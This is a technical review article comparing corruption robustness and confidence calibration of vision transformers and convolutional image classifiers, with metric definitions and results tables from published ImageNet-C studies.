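# Robustness to image corruptions and confidence calibration in transformer and convolutional image classifiers

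## What are corruption robustness and calibration, and how do the two kinds of network differ?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and most research on them uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million images for training and another 50,000, the validation set, for testing. The usual score, accuracy on the validation set, does not measure corruption robustness, which is how well a classifier keeps its accuracy when pictures are noisy, blurred, foggy or badly compressed. It also does not measure calibration, which is how closely a classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to the class it predicts, matches how often it is right. If a classifier is well calibrated, its answers with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. A classifier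 is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower.

Until about 2020, almost every strong image classifier was a convolutional network (CNN). Researchers then adapted transformers from language processing to images, and several studies reported that these vision transformers kept more of their accuracy on corrupted images than CNNs did. In *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) observed that the two transformers in their main comparison were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures, while the two CNNs were overconfident.

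Transformers are reported to be less confident than CNNs but more robust to corruption, a combination that Kim and colleagues found odd. An image classified with low confidence presumably lies close to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, so a small disturbance should push it across. The less confident network should therefore be the more fragile one. Kim and colleagues explain the discrepancy by proposing that the transformer's internal representation space is curved. How much there is to explain depends on what each study measured and on how many things besides architecture differ between a typical CNN and a typical transformer.

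### Convolution and self-attention

A convolutional network uses small filters, which are grids of weights, often three pixels by three. The network places a filter over one spot in the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, and writes the sum of the products into a new grid. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. Each layer uses many filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to the resulting grids, so numbers deeper in the network depend on larger areas of the image. Between convolutions, a normalisation step rescales the numbers to keep training stable, and an activation function applies a simple nonlinear rule to each number. The classic activation function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

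*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, the standard example of a CNN. Each ResNet block computes $\mathbf{y} = \mathcal{F}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{x}$, where a few layers produce $\mathcal{F}(\mathbf{x})$ and a shortcut adds the block's input $\mathbf{x}$. The layers only have to learn a correction to that input. ResNet-50, which has 50 layers, is the CNN used in most comparisons. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) widened ResNet, replaced its normalisation and trained it on up to 300 million images.

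In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) dropped the sliding filter. Their vision transformer, ViT, cuts the image into squares, so a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The network multiplies each square's pixel values by a learned matrix to produce a vector, then adds another learned vector that marks the square's position. An extra vector, which initially contains no image information, joins the sequence to collect the information used to classify the image.

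Then comes self-attention. From every vector the network computes a query, a key and a value. The product of one patch's query with another patch's key gives a score for how much the first should draw on the second. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the patch's new vector is the weighted sum of all the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

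Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of the patches, and $d$ is the dimension of each query. The mixing weights depend on the image, whereas a convolution's filter weights stay fixed after training. After each attention step, a small two-layer network processes each vector separately, using the activation function GELU, a smoother version of ReLU. The base model, ViT-B, performs both steps twelve times before a final layer computes the class scores from the extra vector.

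From the first layer onwards, ViT can combine information from any patches in the image. It therefore has to learn from data that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, both of which are built into a CNN. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViT scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size when trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation. After pretraining on 14 to 300 million images, it matched or beat the best CNNs of the time.

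That weakness came largely from training. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) kept the ViT-B architecture unchanged, adapted the training to a smaller dataset and called the result DeiT-B. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021) report in *Swin Transformer* that, with ImageNet as the only training data and the same image resolution, ViT-B reaches 77.9 percent accuracy and DeiT-B 83.1 percent. Two checkpoints (sets of trained weights) of the same architecture can therefore differ in accuracy by about five points without any extra training images.

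Swin is a transformer that restores some of the locality of convolutional networks. It starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels and restricts self-attention to windows of 7 by 7 patches, so the computation needed for attention grows in proportion to the number of patches instead of its square. Every second layer shifts the windows by three patches so that information can pass between them, and the network merges neighbouring patches between stages.

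Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, started with a ResNet-50 and changed it step by step towards Swin's design, without adding attention. The first step changed only the training recipe: 300 passes through the data instead of 90, a different optimiser, heavier augmentation including mixup and CutMix (training on blends of two images, with blended labels), and label smoothing, which gives the true class slightly less than full probability. This raised accuracy from 76.1 to 78.8 percent. Later steps included larger filters, fewer activation functions, GELU instead of ReLU, and a different kind of normalisation. The final network, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for the Swin model of the same size.

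| Model | Main mixing operation | Normalisation | Activation | Usual training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet | 3×3 convolution | BatchNorm | ReLU | ImageNet (1.28 million images) |
| BiT | 3×3 convolution | GroupNorm, with standardised weights | ReLU | ImageNet, ImageNet-21k (14 million) or JFT-300M (300 million) |
| ConvNeXt | 7×7 convolution, one filter per channel | LayerNorm | GELU | ImageNet, or ImageNet-21k first |
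| ViT | Self-attention over all patches | LayerNorm | GELU | ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M, then ImageNet |
| DeiT | Self-attention over all patches | LayerNorm | GELU | ImageNet |
| Swin | Self-attention in shifted windows | LayerNorm | GELU | ImageNet, or ImageNet-21k first |

ImageNet-21k is called ImageNet-22K in some papers. JFT-300M is a private Google dataset with noisy labels. The three normalisations differ in which numbers they pool to work out the rescaling. BatchNorm pools over a batch of images, GroupNorm over groups of channels within one image, and LayerNorm over the features at a single position.

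A ResNet-50 and a Swin-T differ in about four of the table's columns, and usually in their training recipe as well, so self-attention is only one possible cause of any difference in their robustness or confidence. ConvNeXt and Swin make a much tighter comparison because both use LayerNorm, GELU and nearly the same recipe.

### Measuring robustness with ImageNet-C

The standard test comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs for 15 common corruptions, meaning degradations that nobody designs to fool a classifier, and ran them over the ImageNet validation images. The corruptions fall into four groups:

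- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (as from bit errors)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, from barely visible to very destructive. The resulting 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, 3.75 million images in total, are called ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) so that methods can be tuned without using the main fifteen. Some later studies average over all nineteen.

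Under the ImageNet-C rules, researchers should not train on the benchmark's corruptions, because testing a network on Gaussian noise after training it on Gaussian noise shows little about how it handles unfamiliar corruptions. The rules allow other distortions, ordinary augmentation and extra data in training. Researchers can therefore use a modern training recipe with heavy augmentation, and can also pretrain on 300 million web photographs, some of which are presumably already blurred or badly compressed.

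A plain average of the error rates would be one way to sum up the results. Hendrycks and Dietterich objected that some corruptions are simply harder than others, fog being worse than a change in brightness, and they put every corruption on a common scale by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, the CNN that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

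$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the fifteen values, usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 means that, averaged over corruption types, it makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it misclassifies 76.7 percent of corrupted images. Dividing by AlexNet's error rate also gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors. If AlexNet misclassifies 50 percent of images under one corruption and 80 percent under another, lowering a network's error rate by ten percentage points on each reduces its corruption error by 20 on the first but only 12.5 on the second. Plain accuracy on ImageNet-C does not use this weighting, so it may rank two close models differently than mCE does.

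The mCE has another limitation, which matters more here. A network that is better on clean images will tend to be better on corrupted ones too, even if corruption costs it just as much. So Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative version that subtracts the clean error from every term first:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

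On this measure ResNet-50 scores 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. Improvements in architecture between AlexNet and ResNet-50 had cut the clean error from 43.5 to 23.9 percent but left the additional error from corruption about the same. The reports on transformers looked impressive compared with this lack of progress on corruption.

CNNs already differed from one another in corruption robustness. DenseNet-121, a CNN with denser connections between its layers, has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6 percent) but a lower mCE (73.4). Training a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs together with copies repainted in the style of artworks also lowered its mCE, from 76.7 to 69.3, with no change to the architecture. A claim that transformers beat CNNs on ImageNet-C is therefore incomplete without the CNN's architecture and training method.

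ImageNet-C's fifteen synthetic corruptions do not cover everything that happens to photographs. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, list several benchmarks that followed it. ImageNet-C-bar has ten corruptions chosen to look as different as possible from the original fifteen. ImageNet-3DCC accounts for the geometry of the scene, so that fog thickens with distance.

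Common corruptions are not adversarial perturbations, though both go under the name of robustness. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels, often invisible, that an attacker computes from the classifier itself in order to make it err. Let $f(x)$ be the class that the classifier predicts for image $x$, and $y$ the true class. Corruption robustness is then an average over a set $C$ of corruptions that do not depend on the classifier,

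$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,P\left(f(c(x)) = y\right)\,\right],$$

while adversarial robustness is the worst case over all changes $\delta$ smaller than some budget $b$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P\left(f(x+\delta) = y\right).$$

A network can be robust to corruptions on average and still do badly against worst-case, adversarial changes. The two kinds of robustness are somewhat related. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against adversarial attacks made a classifier's predictions noticeably steadier under everyday disturbances, even though attackers had already broken the defence. But evidence of one kind of robustness is not enough to establish the other. This matters for the puzzle because Kim and colleagues measured how far images lie from the decision boundary by moving them in an adversarial direction, and those distances may not determine how a network handles fog or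 JPEG compression.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. For $K$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the confidence $\hat{p}$ is the largest of them:

$$\hat{p} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The definitions in common use follow Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. With $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class and $Y$ for the true one, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if

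$$P\left(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{p} = p\right) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be right. Hardly any two predictions have exactly the same confidence, so researchers can't check this for every value of $p$. Instead, they sort predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare the share of correct answers in each bin with its average confidence. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for these bins. With perfect calibration, every bar ends on the diagonal. Bars below it show overconfidence, and bars above it show underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may involve only a few images.

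The expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number. For $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, with $B_m$ the set of predictions in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|,$$

where acc is the share of correct answers in the bin and conf the average confidence. The weights take care of bins that are nearly empty. The result still depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and estimates from finite samples carry a bias.

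Because of the absolute value, ECE cannot tell an overconfident classifier from an underconfident one. For a debate about which kind of network is underconfident this is a serious gap, and Kim and colleagues filled it with a signed version:

$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right)$$

A positive sECE means that accuracy exceeds confidence, so the network is underconfident, and a negative sECE means it is overconfident. Without the absolute value, the sum reduces to overall accuracy minus average confidence, so sECE can be computed without bins. However, overconfidence in some confidence ranges can cancel underconfidence in others, which hides miscalibration that ECE would show.

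Take 100 images. The classifier gives 60 of them confidence 0.9 and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.8. It gives the other 40 confidence 0.6 and gets 28 right, an accuracy of 0.7. Both groups are off by 0.10, in opposite directions, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.10$$

$$\text{sECE} = 0.6 \times (-0.10) + 0.4 \times 0.10 = -0.02.$$

Every group of predictions is off by at least ten points, even though the signed figure suggests a classifier that is almost calibrated and only slightly overconfident. An ECE of 0.10 alone is equally consistent with a classifier that is overconfident everywhere and one that is underconfident everywhere. The bins all err in the same direction only when the absolute value of sECE equals ECE.

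Neither number measures accuracy or robustness. This classifier gets 76 of the 100 images right. If it assigned a confidence of 0.76 to every image, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help identify the images it is more likely to get wrong. Robustness compares accuracy on corrupted images with accuracy on clean ones and does not involve confidence, so a classifier can be both robust and underconfident. The two properties are in tension only if one also assumes that low confidence marks images close to the decision boundary.

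The simplest repair for bad calibration is temperature scaling. One divides all the logits by a single positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.67. A temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.51, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.87. An overconfident classifier needs $T$ above 1, and an underconfident one needs $T$ below 1. Dividing all the logits by $T$ doesn't change which is largest, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same. To find $T$, one picks the value that maximizes the likelihood of the true labels on images not used in training.

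Temperature scaling adjusts all predictions with a single number, so it can correct only general overconfidence or underconfidence. In the example of the 100 images, a higher temperature would bring the 0.9 group's confidence down towards its true accuracy of 0.8, but it would also push the 0.6 group's confidence further below its accuracy of 0.7. Temperature scaling is also useful for comparing networks, because any calibration error that remains afterwards is not due to general overconfidence or underconfidence, at least on images like those used to fit the temperature.

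### The overconfident networks of 2017

Guo and colleagues gave CNNs their reputation for overconfidence. They compared a five-layer LeNet, a 1990s CNN, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny images in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, with an ECE of 4.85 percent. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, with an ECE of 16.53 percent. The errors were smaller on ImageNet, at 5.48 percent for a ResNet-152 and 6.28 percent for a DenseNet-161.

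Temperature scaling removed most of this.

| Network and dataset | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 6.28% | 1.99% |

Guo and colleagues were surprised that temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, worked so well. They had also tried methods with far more parameters and found them no better on images. This suggests that the networks' confidence was mostly wrong in the same way across images.

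Guo and colleagues then looked for what had changed since LeNet. On CIFAR-100, ECE grew when they made a ResNet deeper or wider, when they added BatchNorm to a six-layer CNN (even though accuracy rose slightly), and when they weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Calibration kept improving with stronger weight decay well past the point where accuracy was best, so tuning for accuracy alone leaves weight decay too weak for the best calibration. The researchers did not claim to have shown causes, and these experiments all used small images.

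They offered a plausible mechanism. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for each image is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can lower this loss further only by raising its confidence, and it has the capacity to do so. Its confidence on new images also rises, but its accuracy on them does not keep up. In one of their training runs, the test error fell from 29 to 27 percent while the likelihood on test images was getting worse. The argument assumes that training rewards full certainty about the true class. Label smoothing and mixup, which are both used to train ConvNeXt, remove that reward.

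*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 models from 16 families and found that the trend of better networks being worse calibrated had not continued. For some years, people had expected it to. ViT and other networks without convolutions were among the best calibrated on clean images. BiT, a convolutional network of the ResNet type, was also well calibrated before any rescaling.

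## Do transformers classify corrupted images better than convolutional networks?

The vision transformers of 2021 classified corrupted images clearly better than the ResNets of the time. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with transformer-style components and training, has narrowed the gap. In a survey of work up to 2024 that compared many models on the same test, Swin transformers were still about two to four percentage points more accurate on ImageNet-C than ConvNeXts of the same size, though two ViTs with different pretraining can differ by more than that.

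### The first comparisons

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) tested already trained ViT models and widened ResNets from the BiT project on ImageNet-C. The models were either trained on ImageNet alone or pretrained on ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The scores are averages over all nineteen corruptions and five severities. The table pairs models with nearly equal clean accuracy. In the model names, "/16" is the patch width in pixels, and "x3" means three times the usual number of channels.

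| Pretraining data | Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 86M | 77.9% | 52.2% |
| None beyond ImageNet | ResNet-101x1 | 45M | 78.0% | 50.2% |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-B/16 | 86M | 84.0% | 65.8% |
| ImageNet-21k | ResNet-50x3 | 207M | 84.1% | 59.9% |
| JFT-300M | ViT-L/16 | 307M | 87.1% | 76.1% |
| JFT-300M | ResNet-152x4 | 965M | 87.3% | 73.4% |

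ViT was ahead in all three pairs, by 2.0, 6.0 and 2.7 points. Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded that ViTs are at least as robust as ResNets when pretrained on enough data, but less robust than ResNets of comparable size when trained only on ImageNet. The ImageNet-only conclusion holds for the large ViT but not for ViT-B/16, which classified corrupted images more accurately than even the much bigger ResNet-50x3 (51.1 percent).

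Whether ViT-L/16 or ResNet-101x3 does better on corrupted images depends on the training data. With ImageNet alone, ViT-L/16 was 4.1 points behind. Much of that gap reflected lower general accuracy, since ViT-L/16 was also 3.8 points behind on clean images. With ImageNet-21k, it was 7.0 points ahead on corrupted images. The lead was nearly the same, at 6.9 points, with JFT-300M, which has over twenty times as many images as ImageNet-21k.

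Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, focused on the same pair, ViT-L/16 and ResNet-101x3, which they call BiT R101x3. Both models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and had published clean accuracies of about 85 percent, though the ViT had fewer parameters. The ViT had an mCE of 45.5, compared with 58.3 for BiT (lower is better), and its accuracy on corrupted images was about ten points higher. However, the best mCE they listed was 28.3, from Noisy Student, a CNN trained on a very large set of images labelled by another network.

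ViT's lead over BiT is ten points in Paul and Chen's study and seven in the earlier one by Bhojanapalli and colleagues. The earlier study included the four extra corruptions, but the main reason for the difference is probably how the images were prepared for BiT. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) found that BiT R101x3 classifies 84.2 percent of clean ImageNet images correctly with its recommended input settings, but only 78.2 percent with the standard procedure, which shrinks each image to 256 pixels and crops it to 224. Paul and Chen took their clean accuracies from the original papers instead of measuring them. On a different dataset, ImageNet-9, their BiT scores are within 0.05 points of those that Pinto and colleagues obtained with the standard procedure. If they ran ImageNet-C the same way, BiT started about six points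 below its published accuracy, and the ten-point lead overstates ViT's advantage.

The results by corruption type are still informative. These are the accuracies that Paul and Chen measured at the highest severity, in percent:

| Corruption | ViT-L/16 | BiT R101x3 | ViT-B/16 | BiT R50x3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 39.1 | 36.3 | 23.3 | 36.0 |
| Shot noise | 40.0 | 36.5 | 26.3 | 36.7 |
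| Impulse noise | 42.1 | 38.2 | 25.4 | 37.6 |
| Defocus blur | 36.7 | 33.8 | 31.7 | 31.6 |
| Glass blur | 36.3 | 16.3 | 28.8 | 16.7 |
| Motion blur | 49.7 | 38.5 | 43.4 | 30.4 |
| Zoom blur | 47.7 | 36.9 | 39.9 | 31.9 |
| Snow | 52.8 | 36.5 | 46.1 | 30.7 |
| Frost | 51.5 | 43.8 | 46.0 | 43.0 |
| Fog | 48.0 | 26.6 | 42.1 | 31.9 |
| Brightness | 74.5 | 64.6 | 72.0 | 64.4 |
| Contrast | 18.9 | 17.3 | 12.9 | 21.4 |
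| Elastic stretching | 49.9 | 27.5 | 41.9 | 22.4 |
| Pixelation | 70.1 | 56.9 | 60.8 | 53.8 |
| JPEG compression | 63.5 | 56.1 | 57.5 | 57.4 |

ViT-L/16 beats BiT R101x3 on every corruption, by 20 points or more on elastic stretching, fog and glass blur, but by only 3 to 4 points on the three kinds of noise. Paul and Chen singled out contrast as the weak spot of ViTs, but noise seems to me to be another for ViT-B/16. It is 10 to 13 points behind BiT R50x3 on every kind of noise, even though BiT probably had the unfavourable input settings. Judging by these figures, someone who expects grainy pictures taken in low light has no reason to choose ViT-B/16 over BiT R50x3, whatever their averages over the fifteen corruptions.

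Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, found a similar pattern, with a larger ViT advantage on zoom blur and snow than on Gaussian noise. In their main comparison, the CNN was trained on far more images than the ViT. One of their ResNet-50s was pretrained on roughly a billion hashtagged social media images (semi-weakly supervised training), while ViT-B/16 was pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

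| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-L/16 | 82.89% | 64.11% | 45.46 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.43% | 58.85% | 51.98 |
| ResNet-50, semi-weakly supervised | 81.18% | 52.03% | 60.49 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 76.47% | 47.00% | 67.35 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 39.17% | 76.70 |

ViT-B/16 and the semi-weakly supervised ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy on clean images, but ViT-B/16's accuracy on corrupted images was 6.8 percentage points higher. A shortage of training images can't explain this gap, but model size might, because ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many parameters. Benz and colleagues warn that it is nearly impossible to rule out every factor other than architecture when using publicly available checkpoints.

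Something other than self-attention may account for part of ViT's advantage on corrupted images. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches as ViT does, but it mixes them with learned weights that stay the same for every image, so it has neither attention nor ordinary convolutions. Mixer-B/16 had about the same clean accuracy as an ordinary ResNet-50 but was 7.8 points better on corrupted images. This is only suggestive, because Mixer-B/16 is also a larger network than ResNet-50.

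### Matching size, clean accuracy and training

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that early comparisons had set small CNNs against much larger transformers and had trained the networks differently. They therefore trained ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, and DeiT-S, a small ViT with about 22 million, on ImageNet alone for 100 passes through the data (epochs) each. The two models reached nearly the same clean accuracy, 76.9 and 76.8 percent.

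The training recipes still differed at this stage. ResNet-50 used the classic recipe of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a learning rate that drops in three steps, and no regularisation except weight decay. DeiT-S used the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve, and augmentation with mixup, CutMix and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions such as rotations and colour changes. DeiT-S normally trains for 300 epochs with further regularisation, which the researchers removed for the shorter run.

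On ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, DeiT-S scored 48.0 and ResNet-50 scored 57.9. Bai and colleagues label these figures mCE, but they are probably not on the usual AlexNet-normalized scale. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7 on that scale, while Benz and colleagues measured its plain average error at 60.8 percent, which is much closer to 57.9. If the figures are plain error rates, DeiT-S was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50, and the figures are not directly comparable with the mCE values of other studies.

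The researchers then tried to remove the gap by changing how ResNet-50 trains.

| Network and training (100 epochs) | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, classic recipe | 76.9% | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, cosine schedule | 77.4% | 56.9 |
| ResNet-50, cosine schedule and AdamW | 76.4% | 59.3 |
| ResNet-50, all of the DeiT-S recipe | 76.3% | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine schedule, all three augmentations | 76.4% | 54.0 |
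| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine schedule, RandAugment and mixup | 75.7% | 52.3 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 48.0 |

Copying the full DeiT-S recipe to ResNet-50 reduced DeiT-S's 9.9-point lead by only 2.3 points. AdamW made ResNet-50 worse, and adding CutMix to RandAugment and mixup did not help on corrupted images. The best combination kept SGD and used the cosine schedule, RandAugment and mixup, which reduced the lead to 4.3 points.

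Bai and colleagues concluded from this that differences in training are not the key to the gap. I think their numbers support a weaker claim, because changes to the recipe removed more than half of it (5.6 of 9.9 points). The remaining 4.3 points are evidence that architecture matters, but the match is again imperfect because the most robust ResNet-50 had lost about a point of clean accuracy. They also could not run the opposite test on equal terms, since DeiT-S overfits and becomes much less accurate without strong augmentation.

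Their next experiment tested whether robustness depends on what a network is taught. It used distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's class probabilities. Each student stayed close to the usual robustness of its own architecture. A ResNet-50 with DeiT-S as its teacher scored 54.2, compared with 55.6 for the same network and recipe without a teacher. A DeiT-S with a ResNet-50 as its teacher scored 49.3, only slightly worse than the 48.0 it reached on its own.

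This is decent evidence that the two architectures generalise differently even when they learn from the same targets, but weaker evidence that ResNet-50 cannot be made as robust. The student is trained to match the teacher only on the training images, and two networks can agree closely on those and still behave differently on foggy images.

The evidence for self-attention in particular comes from a hybrid network. Bai and colleagues fed the output of a ResNet-18 block into a small DeiT, for a total of about 21 million parameters, and trained the network with the DeiT recipe. It did better than ResNet-50 and worse than DeiT-S, as one would expect if transformer blocks provide robustness. However, the gains they quote are 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet, and neither dataset tests common corruptions. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies,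 and Stylized-ImageNet removes the local texture from images.

The case for self-attention rests mostly on ruling out other explanations. Training does not close the gap, distillation does not transfer the robustness, and adding transformer blocks helps. But a transformer block also includes LayerNorm, GELU and a small network applied to each patch separately, and DeiT-S starts by cutting the image into large patches. The experiments do not show whether self-attention or another part of this design is responsible. Other researchers later tested the parts by building them into CNNs without attention. The advantage was also specific to unusual or degraded images, since Bai and colleagues found that ResNet-50 could match DeiT-S against adversarial perturbations.

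A final set of runs used the full 300-epoch DeiT setup for both kinds of network.

| Network (300 epochs) | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 50.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.2% | 45.8 |
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 42.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 82.1% | 40.8 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8% | 38.0 |

These runs are the most useful in the study because the training is the same and the clean accuracies are close. DeiT-S is 3.0 points better than ResNet-101, which has twice as many parameters, and DeiT-B is 2.8 points better than ResNet-200. The longer and heavier training alone took ResNet-50 from 57.9 to 50.3. I think the architecture accounts for about three of the original 9.9 points once clean accuracy and training are equal, and the training recipe for the rest.

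### The reply from modern convolutional networks

Pinto and colleagues objected that ResNet-50 was seven years old by 2022, so a transformer that beat it might only have been a newer network beating an older one. They also argued that cutting DeiT's training to 100 epochs and removing some of its regularisation had matched the training recipes by weakening the transformer. They preferred to compare each family at its best, with its own recipe, and tested ViT and Swin against BiT and ConvNeXt. Their objection to shortened training does not apply to Bai's 300-epoch runs, where the transformer had a smaller but still consistent lead.

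Pinto and colleagues tested classifiers on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R (paintings, embroidery and other renditions), ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) and ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs), but not on ImageNet-C. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were almost equally accurate. Swin-L was 1.3 points more accurate on ImageNet-A, and ConvNeXt-L was 0.1 to 1.2 points more accurate on the other three. The study found no clear winner between modern CNNs and transformers, but it has no results on noise, blur or compression. It therefore doesn't show whether ConvNeXt handles those corruptions as well as a transformer does, although people sometimes cite it as if it settled the question of robustness in general.

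The study shows that comparisons with BiT depend heavily on input settings. The largest BiT scored 30.8 percent on ImageNet-A with the standard settings and 58.5 percent with the recommended ones, a bigger change than most of the reported differences between architectures. Scores for ConvNeXt and the transformers hardly changed.

In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024) compared two closely matched models, ConvNeXt-B and a ViT-B/16 trained with DeiT III, an improved version of the DeiT recipe. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. They each had just under 90 million parameters, needed similar amounts of computation, and classified 85.5 percent of clean images correctly. The researchers argued that earlier studies had put CNNs at a disadvantage by comparing ViTs with ResNets, which were trained with older methods and lacked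 components such as LayerNorm.

They tested the ConvNeXt and the ViT on seven variants of ImageNet, including ImageNet-C, and found similar average accuracy. The same was true of a second pair trained to match 400 million web images with their captions, a method called CLIP. This is good evidence that a modern CNN is not generally more brittle than a transformer. It is weaker evidence about corruption, because only ImageNet-C tests that. ImageNet-Real, for example, uses the ordinary validation images with corrected labels. The average across all seven could easily hide a difference of a few points on noise and blur.

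The paper is also inconsistent about robustness. Its robustness section describes the two architectures as similar on average, but its conclusion lists robustness as an advantage of the supervised ConvNeXt. I would rely on the more cautious statement, that they are similar, because the researchers used already trained models and could not control the number or quality of the images each was trained on.

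### A common test for many models

The survey by Wang and colleagues fills part of this gap. They evaluated many checkpoints with the same program and reported ImageNet-C results separately. The table shows some of their results for models pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Relative mCE counts only the errors that corruption adds.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | mCE | Relative mCE |
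| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89M | 85.5% | 63.2% | 47.1 | 67.5 |
| Swin-B | 88M | 84.7% | 65.0% | 44.7 | 58.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198M | 86.3% | 63.2% | 47.1 | 69.6 |
| Swin-L | 197M | 85.8% | 67.3% | 41.7 | 54.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304M | 84.4% | 68.8% | 39.7 | 46.9 |

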